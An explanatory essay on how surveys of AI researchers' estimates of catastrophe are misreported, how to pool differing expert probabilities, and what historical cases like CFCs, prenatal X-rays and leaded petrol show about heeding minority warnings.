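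These reviews are about the chance of an event, so they don't show what percentage a reader attaches to "a significant minority" of researchers. But such phrases can cover a wide range. Michael and colleagues use "substantial minority" for shares of 23%, 30% and 36% in the same paper. They also print the percentages, so their readers can see what they mean. Someone who borrowed the phrase without the figure would leave readers unable to tell less than a quarter from more than a third. "Significant" is worse, because in statistics it describes a result that chance alone would rarely produce, and a reader may wonder whether the writer means that or just "large".

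### A share of people who each give a probability

The 36% is a share of people. Many results in Grace's surveys are harder to write about because they contain two percentages with different meanings. In 2023, for example, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The 38% is a share of researchers, and the 10% is the lowest probability a researcher could give and still be counted. Writers who shorten such a sentence often drop one of the numbers or swap them.

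A writer who changes the sentence to "there is a 38% chance of catastrophe" has turned a share of people into a probability. The mean probability respondents gave on this question was 9%.

"38% of researchers expect catastrophe" gets the number right but misstates what those researchers think. A researcher who gave catastrophe a 10% chance thinks there is a 90% chance that it won't happen. Grace and colleagues report that about one in ten respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance, so at most about one in ten thought it more likely than not.

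"Researchers see a 10% chance of catastrophe" omits how many researchers gave such answers and presents the minimum answer in that group as the group's estimate. But 62% of respondents gave less than 10%, and many of the other 38% gave more than 10%.

We can learn little about the average probability from the share of respondents who reached a threshold. Suppose 38% of respondents answered exactly 10% and everyone else answered 0%. The mean would be 0.38 × 10%, or 3.8%. If the same 38% answered 100% and everyone else answered just under 10%, the mean would be almost 38% + 0.62 × 10%, or about 44%. "38% gave at least a 10% chance" is true in both cases, so a writer who wants to convey how high the estimates were also has to give the median or the mean.

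Health communicators have a similar problem with single percentages. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* advises against writing "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because a reader can't tell which people the 10% refers to. It is clearer to write that every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop the disease. The advice works for the share of researchers but not for the probability of catastrophe, because there is only one humanity. Writers can therefore keep the two numbers apart by counting the researchers and leaving the probability as a percentage, as in "38 of every 100 respondents gave it at least a 10% chance."

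AI Impacts uses a different short form, saying that "the median view puts at least a 5% chance" on extinction or something similar. This is accurate, but some readers could mistake "the median view" for a view that researchers reached together.

Yes-or-no answers don't show how likely each expert thinks catastrophe is. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* asked five experts that question and reported that three said no. The article also cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades, but the three-to-two count includes no such probabilities, so it can't show how far apart the five experts are. Five people chosen for an article also can't show what share of the field would say no, so "60% of experts" would be a serious misreport.

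### From "plausible" to "will"

News reports on the 2022 survey mostly erred by overstating the respondents' claim. Electronic Specifier wrote that more than a third of experts "believe that AI will cause" a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war this century. The respondents had agreed only that it is plausible that AI could cause one. Further down, the article misquoted the survey's sentence, replacing "plausible" with "possible". This weakens the claim, since people who find a catastrophe far-fetched might still admit that it is possible.

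Writing in the business magazine Fortune, Bove (2023) was more careful with the verb and kept "could" in *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*. But after reporting that many experts expect AI to be a watershed for society, he added that 36% "don't mean that as a positive". Most of that 36% probably did expect a positive result overall, since Michael and colleagues found that 23% of all respondents both thought a catastrophe plausible and expected their field's future effect on the world to be good.

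Bove also wrote that Stanford University had surveyed the researchers. Michael's team had done the survey, and Stanford had included the result in its annual report on AI. Someone who sees the same 36% attributed to both could easily mistake it for two surveys that agree.

Both outlets wrote of a "nuclear-level" catastrophe. The wording probably comes from the survey paper, which gives each question a short label. Respondents never saw the label for this question, "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe". It omits the question's word "plausible", so a journalist who works from the label would miss that qualifier.

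In *A Third Of AI Researchers Think AI Could Cause "Catastrophic" Outcomes*, Felton (2022) kept the word "plausible" in the body of the article and reported the objections to the question. But he also wrote that a significant proportion of the field believes AI "could lead to humanity's destruction", although the survey didn't ask about extinction. His headline also referred to researchers in computational linguistics as AI researchers in general.

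### From "at least 5%" to "5%"

Many of the errors in reporting Grace's 2023 survey went the other way. The survey found that 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The New York Post's *Could AI cause human extinction?* reported that 58% believe "there is a 5% chance" of extinction or another catastrophe. Leaving out "at least" makes it seem that all these researchers gave the same low estimate. In fact, 38% of all respondents gave 10% or more, so about two thirds of the Post's 58% gave at least double the probability that the article attributes to them.

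FOX 32 Chicago's headline, *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction*, overstates the result because it omits the share of researchers, and 42% of respondents gave less than 5%. The article's text gives the share but omits "at least", so it understates the result in the same way as the Post. An accurate sentence needs both the share and "at least".

The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* made two errors that both understated participants' concern. It reported that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome, leaving out the words "at least" before "5%". It also applied the 48% to all participants, although Grace and colleagues give that figure for respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The share among all respondents was ten percentage points higher.

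Other reports presented the median as if it were the researchers' shared estimate. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* did this, and its opening sentence also attached the 5% to the wrong question. It gave a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, but the version of the question about losing control of AI had a median of 10%. The article therefore made researchers sound more united, and less worried about losing control of AI, than they were.

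IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called the 5% the "mean prediction", but it was the median. The means for the two versions of the question the article describes were 16.2% and 14.4%, about three times as high. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) joked that experts "only" offered an average estimate of 5%. "Average" can refer to the median, but most readers will take it as the mean, for which 5% is too low, and the word "only" plays the number down further.

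A median estimate of 5% is also easy to misremember as "5% of AI researchers fear human extinction", which turns a probability into a share of people. The opposite mistake turns 38% of researchers into a 38% chance. In the group whose median was 5%, 47% gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance, so the misremembered sentence would shrink the worried share from nearly half of respondents to one in twenty.

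## Whether an unworried majority settles the question

A reader who learns that most AI researchers think a catastrophe unlikely may decide that she can stop worrying about it, as she would if most engineers told her that a bridge was safe. People who think she is wrong to stop there usually argue in steps:

1. Experts disagree about how probable a catastrophe is, and a probability isn't a yes-or-no fact.
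2. A sensible summary of the disagreement uses everyone's probability, including the minority's.
3. A small probability of a very large loss can justify precautions.
4. Society can therefore have good reason to guard against a catastrophe that most experts think unlikely.

The steps are fairly sound, but they don't show how much precaution society should take. That depends partly on how one combines the probabilities, and the two usual methods can give very different results.

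### A disagreement about probability

Several famous people who are alarmed about AI still think extinction is unlikely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance and Elon Musk's of up to 20%. If a reporter asked them a yes-or-no question about whether AI will wipe out humanity, both would presumably answer no, as would Yann LeCun, who is unworried. Their answers would hide their disagreement with him about the size of the risk, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do.

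Some critics doubt that such probabilities mean anything, because nobody can check them. Katja Grace answers in the AI Impacts FAQ that policymakers can't avoid guessing, because rushing a technology and regulating it carefully are both bets on how large its benefits and harms will be. She is right, but that doesn't make the experts' guesses accurate. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack skill in forecasting.

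### The lowest possible mean

If a share s of experts gives a catastrophe at least probability p, the mean probability across all the experts is at least s × p. In Grace's 2023 survey, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, so the mean was at least 3.8%, even if the other 62% gave it no chance.

Adding more thresholds raises this minimum. In the same survey, 58% gave at least 5% and about one in ten gave at least 25%. The lowest answers that fit all three results are 25% from a tenth of respondents, 10% from the next 28%, 5% from the next 20%, and zero from everyone else. Their mean is 6.3%, compared with the actual mean of 9%.

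The median has no such minimum, because it could be zero as long as fewer than half of the experts are above the threshold. Whether a worried minority guarantees a sizeable overall probability therefore depends on which summary one chooses.

### Two ways to pool ten experts

A pooled probability is a single probability computed from the differing probabilities of several people. The simplest method is to take the mean:

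pooled probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The main alternative uses odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 1% is 1 to 99 and 30% is 3 to 7. To get the geometric mean of the odds, one multiplies all n odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

pooled odds O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

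pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

In *Geometric Pooling*, the philosophers Pettigrew and Weisberg define a more general version for several possible outcomes. For each outcome, they take the geometric mean of the probabilities, then rescale these means so that they add up to 100%. With two outcomes, such as catastrophe and no catastrophe, this gives the same answer as the formula above.

If six of ten experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, one at 5% and three at 30%, the mean is 10.1%. The other method takes the tenth root of the product of the ten odds, which is about 0.037, or a probability of 3.5%. The six unworried experts might instead be much more confident and say 0.01%.

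| Summary | Six experts say 1% | Six experts say 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 0.01% |
| Mean | 10.1% | 9.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.23% |

The mean barely changes, because each expert who goes from 1% to 0.01% lowers the total by less than one percentage point, and we then divide that total by ten. The geometric mean of odds falls to about a fifteenth of its earlier value, because it multiplies the odds together and six of them are now a hundred times smaller.

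With this second method, it matters a great deal whether the majority thinks catastrophe is unlikely or almost impossible. A comment in *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, an online discussion of a 2023 public debate on AI risk, makes a similar point with an imagined argument. One side says that a 10% chance of killing eight billion people would obviously deserve attention. The other replies that the real chance is "1-in-a-gazillion". The commenter thinks the real disagreement is about how likely catastrophe is, and that the two sides should argue about that directly.

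### How firmly the majority dismisses the danger

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 64% of respondents gave a probability above zero to both an extremely good outcome from AI and an extremely bad one, so at most 36% ruled out the bad one. Only 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, but 70% of those asked thought society should give more priority to AI safety research. If the groups who answered these two questions were alike, many people who put the chance below 10% must also want more safety research.

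In the same survey, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. That is a sign of impatience with the worriers, but the question didn't specify whose concerns, and respondents may have been thinking of the general public.

The surveys don't distinguish well between 1% and one in a million. Grace suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% should be tiny fractions of a percent. She correctly notes that this would not change the median and would barely change the mean. It would, however, greatly change the geometric mean of odds. Nobody can calculate that mean from the raw answers to her basic extinction question, because some people answered 0% and others 100%. The odds are zero for 0% and infinite for 100%, and their product is undefined.

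An analyst could replace the zeros with a small number, but the result would depend on the number chosen. If a fifth of the answers were zeros, replacing them with 0.0001% instead of 0.1% would make the pooled odds about four times smaller. Anyone who reports a geometric mean for such a survey should therefore explain how they handled the zeros.

### When each method works

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, describes a case in which the mean is exactly right. Suppose one of several experts gives well-judged probabilities based on everything the others know, but you can't tell which one. If one expert says 10% and another 1%, you should settle on the mean, 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds would give about 3.2%.

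The essay also shows that geometric averaging can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Three experts consider three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, each event should get a third, which is the arithmetic mean. Taking the geometric mean of the odds for each event gives 32.5% each, or 97.5% in total. Rescaling fixes this, but then the probability of one event depends on whether anybody asked about the others.

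Geometric pooling does better than averaging when people have different pieces of evidence, as in an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg. Somebody tosses a coin twice, and you see only that the first toss landed heads, while a friend sees only that the second landed tails. Together, you know that the result was heads and then tails. Pooling your probabilities for the four possible sequences geometrically gives exactly that answer, because you or your friend has ruled out each of the others. With the starting probabilities in their example, averaging would give the true sequence only a one-in-three chance.

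But Pettigrew and Weisberg also describe a coin-toss case in which averaging works well. If you and your friend each watch a large and equal number of separate tosses, then state only the probability that the next toss will be heads, the average of your answers will be close to the probability you would give after seeing all the tosses.

Sometimes the right answer is outside the range of the experts' answers. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who each give a claim a 50% chance, find independent evidence against it, and end at 25%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence should go down to 10%. If the experts had instead begun at 10% and risen to 25%, someone with both pieces of evidence should go up to 50%. Both experts report 25% in each case, so no formula that uses only their final answers can get both cases right.

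On questions with known outcomes, geometric pooling has a good record. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared methods on 69 questions about world politics and found that the geometric mean of odds predicted better than the mean or the median. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* reports that data from the forecasting site Metaculus also favour medians and geometric averages over the mean. But these tests used questions that would be settled fairly soon, and we can't check which method is more accurate for human extinction.

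Whether to combine AI researchers' estimates with the mean or the geometric mean depends on why the researchers disagree. The mean is better if they start from incompatible assumptions, for example about whether present methods can lead to systems more capable than people, and only one set of assumptions is right. The case for the geometric mean is stronger if each researcher has already taken the others' arguments into account.

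It is unclear how far survey answers reflect that kind of careful judgement. The essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that AI researchers show far less concern in public than one would expect if half of them see at least a 10% chance that their work leads to catastrophe. One reader replied that the essay wrongly treats the survey answers as the researchers' considered beliefs. If that reader is right, a precise pooled number would seem more accurate than it is. For the ten imagined experts, it would be more honest to report a range such as "3.5% to 10.1%, depending on the method".

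### What equals owe each other

Philosophers have asked what experts themselves should do when they disagree with epistemic peers, people who have about the same evidence and the same ability to judge it.

David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. They have been right equally often in the past, so each should now think the other's answer about as likely to be right as their own. By the same reasoning, both the majority and the minority of AI experts would have to revise their estimates if they regarded one another as peers. If all ten experts moved to the mean, the six at 1% would raise their estimates tenfold, and the three at 30% would lower theirs by about two thirds.

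Christensen allows an exception when the friend's answer is plainly absurd. If the friend announced a share of $450, more than the whole bill, one could reasonably conclude that the friend had made a mistake. Some sceptics see talk of extinction as the same kind of mistake. But the person who rejects the $450 can point to the total on the bill, and a sceptic would need evidence about as clear to be equally justified.

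Adam Elga argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) for giving peers equal weight, but he thinks this rule applies less often than it seems to. In a dispute about abortion, for example, the two sides also disagree about many related questions, so they may never have considered each other reliable on the subject. The dispute about AI is similar. If two researchers disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether it will have goals of its own and whether people could switch it off, each has little reason to regard the other as a peer on extinction.

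Thomas Kelly objects to automatically averaging opinions when people disagree. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he argues that the original evidence still counts after people have announced their opinions, so someone who judged it correctly has less reason to change their view than someone who judged it badly. If he is right, neither a majority nor an average can replace looking at the arguments. That advice is useful to researchers but less so to outsiders, because they often can't judge the arguments and have to decide which experts to trust, a problem Alvin Goldman has studied.

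### Why researchers aren't a jury

The best mathematical reason to trust a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose people vote on a question with two possible answers, each person is more likely than not to be right, and their votes are independent. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100%. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% in a group of 101.

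The theorem can make a modest majority seem much too convincing. Suppose 100 such voters split 64 to 36, as the computational linguists did over whether a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right would be about 85,000 to 1, which is far more certainty than such a survey can justify.

The main problem is that researchers' opinions are not fully independent. Researchers study the same textbooks, read the same papers and listen to the same prominent colleagues, so if one of them is wrong, many others are probably wrong for the same reason. If the 100 voters held only five independent opinions, split three to two, the odds for the majority would be 3 to 2. The same problem applies to the alarmed minority, many of whom have read the same few books about AI risk.

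People's reasons for entering or staying in the field may also influence many answers at once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* raises the possibility that career choice lowers researchers' estimates, since people who think AI is very dangerous may be less likely to work on it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa suspects the opposite bias, arguing that AI experts benefit when others overestimate AI's power and could easily come to overestimate it themselves.

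The theorem also requires each voter to be more likely right than wrong. If each had only a 40% chance of being right, a large majority would almost always be mistaken. We can test a doctor's reliability on past patients, but we have no similar record for testing AI researchers' predictions about extinction. A majority's opinion still counts as evidence, but we can't use Condorcet's theorem to work out how strong that evidence is.

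### The cost of a mistake

A person can think the majority is probably right and still want precautions. The philosopher Richard Rudner explained why in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so someone has to decide when it is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

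Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject claims, because they can state probabilities and let others decide what to do. Researchers in Grace's surveys do roughly this. A reporter who turns their answers into "experts don't expect a catastrophe" accepts a claim instead of reporting probabilities, and decides for readers that the remaining risk is small enough to leave out.

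One way to weigh the remaining risk is by its expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by its probability. By this test, a precaution is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth. With a pooled probability of 10.1%, it would remove about one percentage point of risk, so it would be worth up to about 1% of everything the catastrophe would destroy. With a pooled probability of 0.23%, it would be worth up to about 0.023%, which is still an expected 1.8 million lives if the catastrophe would kill eight billion people.

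The choice of pooling method therefore affects how much is worth giving up to reduce the risk more than whether anything is. Even the lower figure could justify research or inspections, though it might not justify stopping a technology that would save millions of lives.

### The aeroplane comparison

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) made the best-known version of this argument in the New York Times. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, they asked readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. They compared this with a 2022 survey in which, they wrote, half of more than 700 researchers put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI at 10% or more.

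The argument works for aeroplanes. Even if the other engineers all put the chance of a crash at zero, the mean estimate would be 5%, which is far too high for a flight. Passengers also lose little by staying on the ground, so they don't need to know who is right before they refuse to board.

The survey evidence was weaker than the essay implied. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, points out that 738 people took the 2022 survey but only 162 answered the question behind the claim, and that 81 of those gave a probability of at least 10%. That question was about losing control of AI. The essay didn't mention control, so its wording was closer to the broader version of the question, which 149 people answered. Their median answer was 5%, so fewer than half of them gave 10% or more.

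Sundin goes too far in saying the question had a 4% response rate because, as AI Impacts explains, most respondents never saw that version. The whole survey had a response rate of 17%. The question with five outcomes also supports the claim that about half of respondents were alarmed. Grace and colleagues report that 48% of the 559 people who answered it in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The figure fell to 38% a year later.

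The aeroplane comparison is also flawed because most of the respondents, who had published at two machine-learning conferences, had probably not built the systems the essay was about. Sundin adds that in 2023 nobody had built the "aeroplane" or even drawn up plans for it, so asking researchers about its safety was like asking the Wright brothers about the risks of a jumbo jet. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the comparison with 1903 is now less apt. Sundin's objection also applies to claims that AI will be safe, since the Wright brothers could not have shown jumbo jets to be either safe or dangerous.

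Giansiracusa argues that airlines gain from getting passengers home safely and not from calling flying risky, whereas AI experts may benefit when people believe their technology is powerful enough to end the world. That is a reason to be careful with warnings from people who sell AI, but a weaker reason to doubt academics with nothing to sell.

The biggest difference is the choice people face. A passenger who refuses to board loses a trip, while a society that refuses to develop AI loses whatever good AI would have done. Harari and colleagues themselves write that AI could help to defeat cancer. They wanted to slow development down, which is more like having the plane inspected than refusing to fly. But the comparison understates the problem in one respect, because passengers can decide for themselves whether to fly, and people who don't want to take the risk with AI have no way to stay behind.

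Harari and colleagues also compared AI companies with drug companies, which can't sell a new medicine until it has passed safety checks. Giansiracusa, who disliked the essay's use of the survey, loved this point. It is a better comparison because the company has to show that its product is safe, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction.

### If a few extreme answers drive the mean

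High answers raise the mean. Grace's basic extinction question in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so the upper half of the answers must have averaged at least 27%.

A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example of how badly averaging probabilities can go wrong. Nine people estimate the chance of winning a lottery at one in a hundred million, and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about 1%, which would make a cheap ticket look like a good investment. Another reader replies with a case in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate from the length of the sequence and say one in a hundred million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The estimates are the same in both cases, so we have to ask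 what the tenth person knows.

In the AI surveys, more than a few eccentrics raise the mean. In the example with ten experts, leaving out the highest and lowest answers lowers the mean only from 10.1% to 8.75%, because two other experts also said 30%. The minimum of 6.3% for Grace's five-outcome question in 2023 doesn't depend on any answer above 25%. Extreme answers may explain why a mean is 16% instead of 8%, but even without them it wouldn't be close to zero.

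### If any frightening claim would count

Suppose one expert in a thousand gives some bizarre disaster a 50% chance, and the other 999 say one in a million. The mean estimate is about 0.05%. If the disaster would kill eight billion people, the expected loss is about four million lives, and anyone who followed the argument mechanically would spend a great deal of money on preventing it. The geometric mean of the odds, by contrast, is about one in a million.

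Relying only on the mean is a serious problem because a single determined person could direct public spending by naming a large enough disaster. Someone else could claim that the precaution would cause an equally large disaster, and the mean would give no reason to prefer one claim to the other. So a frightening claim also has to come from people with relevant knowledge who can give reasons and answer criticism.

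The share of experts who fear catastrophe also matters. One in a thousand may be a crank, a joker or someone who misread the question, but it is hard to explain the answers of two fifths of a field that way. A claim with that much support at least deserves investigation. The effort would be small compared with the harm of a catastrophe, and it might show that the fear is unfounded.

### What precaution costs, and the people who expect wonders

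Precautions against AI risk can delay medicines and other benefits, or leave the technology to less careful developers. AI researchers seem to agree more about precautions with few drawbacks than about those with serious ones. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, a large majority wanted more safety research, but respondents were divided on slowing down. When asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 39% faster progress and 27% the current speed.

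Anyone who counts the minority's fears also has to count other people's hopes. Sundin reports that in the 2022 survey, the mean probability was 24% for an extremely good long-run outcome and 14% for an extremely bad one. A fifth of respondents gave the extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, so by the s × p rule its mean had to be at least 10%. Sundin jokes that the announcement could just as well have been that AI researchers see a 50% chance of paradise.

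If an extremely good outcome would be as good as extinction would be bad, these means favour developing AI, but they don't show how carefully to do it. A precaution that lowered the chance of the bad outcome from 14% to 12% would be worth taking if the chance of the good one stayed at 24%, but would do more harm than good if that chance fell to 20%.

Much depends on whether precautions prevent the benefits of AI or only postpone them. Humanity can still enjoy a benefit that arrives ten years late, but it can't recover from extinction. Delay can also do irreversible harm, though, if people die in those ten years of a disease that AI would have cured.

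## Scientific minorities whose warnings proved right

People who want a worried minority of AI researchers to be heard often point to scientists who warned of some harm, met disbelief and turned out to be right. Four well-documented cases concern the ozone layer, X-rays in pregnancy, lead in petrol and the spread of COVID-19 through the air. They show what kind of evidence changed minds and how long it took, but they can't show how often such warnings are right, because people remember the ones that were.

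### CFCs and the ozone layer

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a popular group of industrial gases, could damage the ozone layer, which shields life from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. CFCs had replaced refrigerants that could burn or poison people. They also worked well in spray cans, and by 1968 annual sales of CFC aerosols had reached 2.3 billion, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

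Manufacturers liked CFCs because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, rain doesn't wash them out of the air, and they drift upwards for decades. At heights of 20 to 40 kilometres, ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then destroy more ozone.

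Molina and Rowland also calculated how much gas would build up. If a gas lasts T years on average, the air ends up holding about T years' worth of emissions. They estimated that the two main CFCs last 40 to 150 years, and the atmosphere then held about five years' worth. Even if production stopped growing, concentrations would therefore rise to between 8 and 30 times their 1974 level (they gave the range as 10 to 30). They added that because the gas takes years to rise through the atmosphere, any damage would keep getting worse for some time after people noticed it.

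Other scientists soon joined the two men. Atmospheric chemists already knew that nitrogen oxides can destroy ozone in a similar cycle, and Citation Classic (1987), a short retrospective by Rowland, lists a paper on chlorine and ozone that Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone published in 1974. Much of the resistance came from manufacturers. DuPont, the largest, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a hazard. That position was defensible in 1974, when nobody had observed any ozone loss from CFCs. The forecasts also kept changing. Committees of the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, more than 16% in 1979 and 2% to 4% in 1984. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 anyway, but other uses continued to grow.

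In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted so large a loss there. Molina and Rowland had written in 1974 that almost nothing was known about how chlorine reacts on particles in the upper air. Reactions on icy clouds turned out to have opened the ozone hole. Molina and Rowland were right about the danger and its cause, but the most dramatic evidence came from a process their calculations had left out.

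In September 1987, 13 years after the warning, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production. That same month, scientists flying instruments into the ozone hole were finding that ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose. At the 1972 rate of production, industry would have made about ten million tonnes of the two main CFCs in those 13 years. In his Nobel lecture, *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons*, Rowland (1996) still expected large ozone losses every Antarctic spring until the middle of the 21st century, though nobody can say exactly how much of that damage earlier action would have prevented.

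### X-rays in pregnancy

Alice Stewart, a doctor at Oxford, began her survey of childhood cancer in 1956 with a grant of £1,000. A colleague, David Hewitt, had found that a newborn boy's chance of dying of leukaemia had nearly tripled between 1930 and 1955. To find out why, Stewart persuaded local health departments across the country to interview mothers whose children had died of cancer and mothers of healthy children.

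A difference in exposure to X-rays during pregnancy appeared almost at once. The Royal College of Physicians quotes Stewart as recalling that the early answers "were running three to one", though the gap narrowed as more interviews came in. In the 1958 results, children who died of cancer had been X-rayed in the womb twice as often as healthy children, according to Right Livelihood's *Alice Stewart*. Stewart's team was small, and doctors at the time routinely used these X-rays, for example to check a baby's position.

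Critics objected that Stewart had relied on mothers' memories. A woman whose child has died may search her memory of the pregnancy harder than a woman whose child is well, and so report more X-rays even if both had the same number. This is called recall bias, and it was a fair objection to a study of this design.

The Medical Research Council therefore asked Michael Court-Brown, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill to test the finding. Doll and Hill were already famous for linking smoking to lung cancer. Their team started from hospital records of X-rays, so that nobody's memory could distort the result, and followed about 39,000 children. In 1960 they reported nine leukaemia deaths, compared with the roughly 10.5 they would have expected if X-rays had no effect.

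It was sensible for a doctor in 1960 to believe Doll and Hill over Stewart. Their study was better designed, and its result was reassuring. But it recorded only nine deaths, so chance could have hidden an increase in risk of up to about 60%. The result made a doubling of leukaemia risk unlikely, but it was weak evidence that X-rays were safe.

Brian MacMahon, an epidemiologist at Harvard, settled much of the dispute in 1962 with a larger study of more than 700,000 children born in American hospitals. He too used records made before any child fell ill, and he found about 40% more cancer deaths among children exposed to X-rays. Stewart and the statistician George Kneale then looked for a relation between dose and risk, because if X-rays were the cause, children exposed to more of them should develop more cancer. They found one in 1970, in a study that covered ten million children, according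 to *STEWART, Alice Mary*, an entry in a bibliography of medical history.

Sceptics could still suspect that doctors X-rayed women whose pregnancies were already abnormal, and that the abnormality caused the cancer. In 1974 the radiation scientist Robin Mole answered with evidence from twins. Doctors X-rayed twin pregnancies far more often than others, mostly because they were twins, and the exposed twins also had more cancer.

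Hospitals cut back on X-rays over these years, and ultrasound began to replace them in the 1970s, about two decades after Stewart's first paper. In 1997 Doll himself, writing with Richard Wakeford, concluded that X-rays before birth do cause childhood cancer. Their estimate implies about six extra cancers for every 10,000 children who receive a dose typical of the 1950s. An obstetrician could have ordered such X-rays for a whole career without noticing any harm, so doctors' everyday experience was a poor reason to dismiss the warning.

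### Lead in petrol

Oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in 1923 to make engines run more smoothly. Some public health scientists objected at once, and several refinery workers died of lead poisoning the next year. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, a history of the additive, writes that industry ignored the early warnings and financed scientists willing to support it.

Robert Kehoe was the most influential of the industry's scientists. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reports that, from 1925, Kehoe insisted on separating hard facts about harm from expectation and conjecture. In practice, the lead industry was left to regulate itself. Asking for data is reasonable, but under Kehoe's rule the product stayed on sale while others looked for proof of harm, and the industry paid for much of the research.

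Kehoe also had an argument, based on finding lead in people who had never worked with it, including people far from factories. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago Building the case against lead* summarises his conclusion that lead is a natural part of the environment, that humans evolved with it, and that it does no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now treats a level of 3.5 in a child as unusually high.

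While measuring tiny amounts of lead to work out the age of the Earth, Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), discovered that lead from outside contaminated almost everything in his laboratory. He realised that Kehoe's comparison was flawed because Kehoe had compared heavily contaminated people with less contaminated ones and called the second group's lead levels natural. In 1965 Patterson wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". Caltech reports that he put the lead in people's bodies at up to 100 times the level in their preindustrial ancestors. The Oxford Lead Symposium, citing his 1965 paper and a later one, gives a figure of 600 times.

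Patterson could check his claim by measuring the lead in old ice. If most of the lead was recent pollution, snow that fell long ago should contain much less of it. In 1969 he and his colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's ice had increased more than a hundredfold since 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940.

Patterson had shown how much lead people carried, but he was not a doctor and had little evidence of what ordinary levels of lead did to them. That was a reason to start medical studies. It doesn't excuse the National Research Council's decision in 1971 to leave him, the leading expert on measuring environmental lead, off its panel on lead in the air.

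The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman helped fill the gap in 1979. He collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in Massachusetts, because teeth store lead for years while blood mostly reflects recent exposure. Children with high lead levels scored about four points lower on an IQ test than children with low levels, even after he allowed for differences such as their parents' education. The Oxford Lead Symposium credits him with the highest methodological standards, but that is too generous, because a panel advising the US Environmental Protection Agency criticised his analysis in 1983 and he had to redo it. The new analysis still showed the effect, and other teams then found similar effects in other children.

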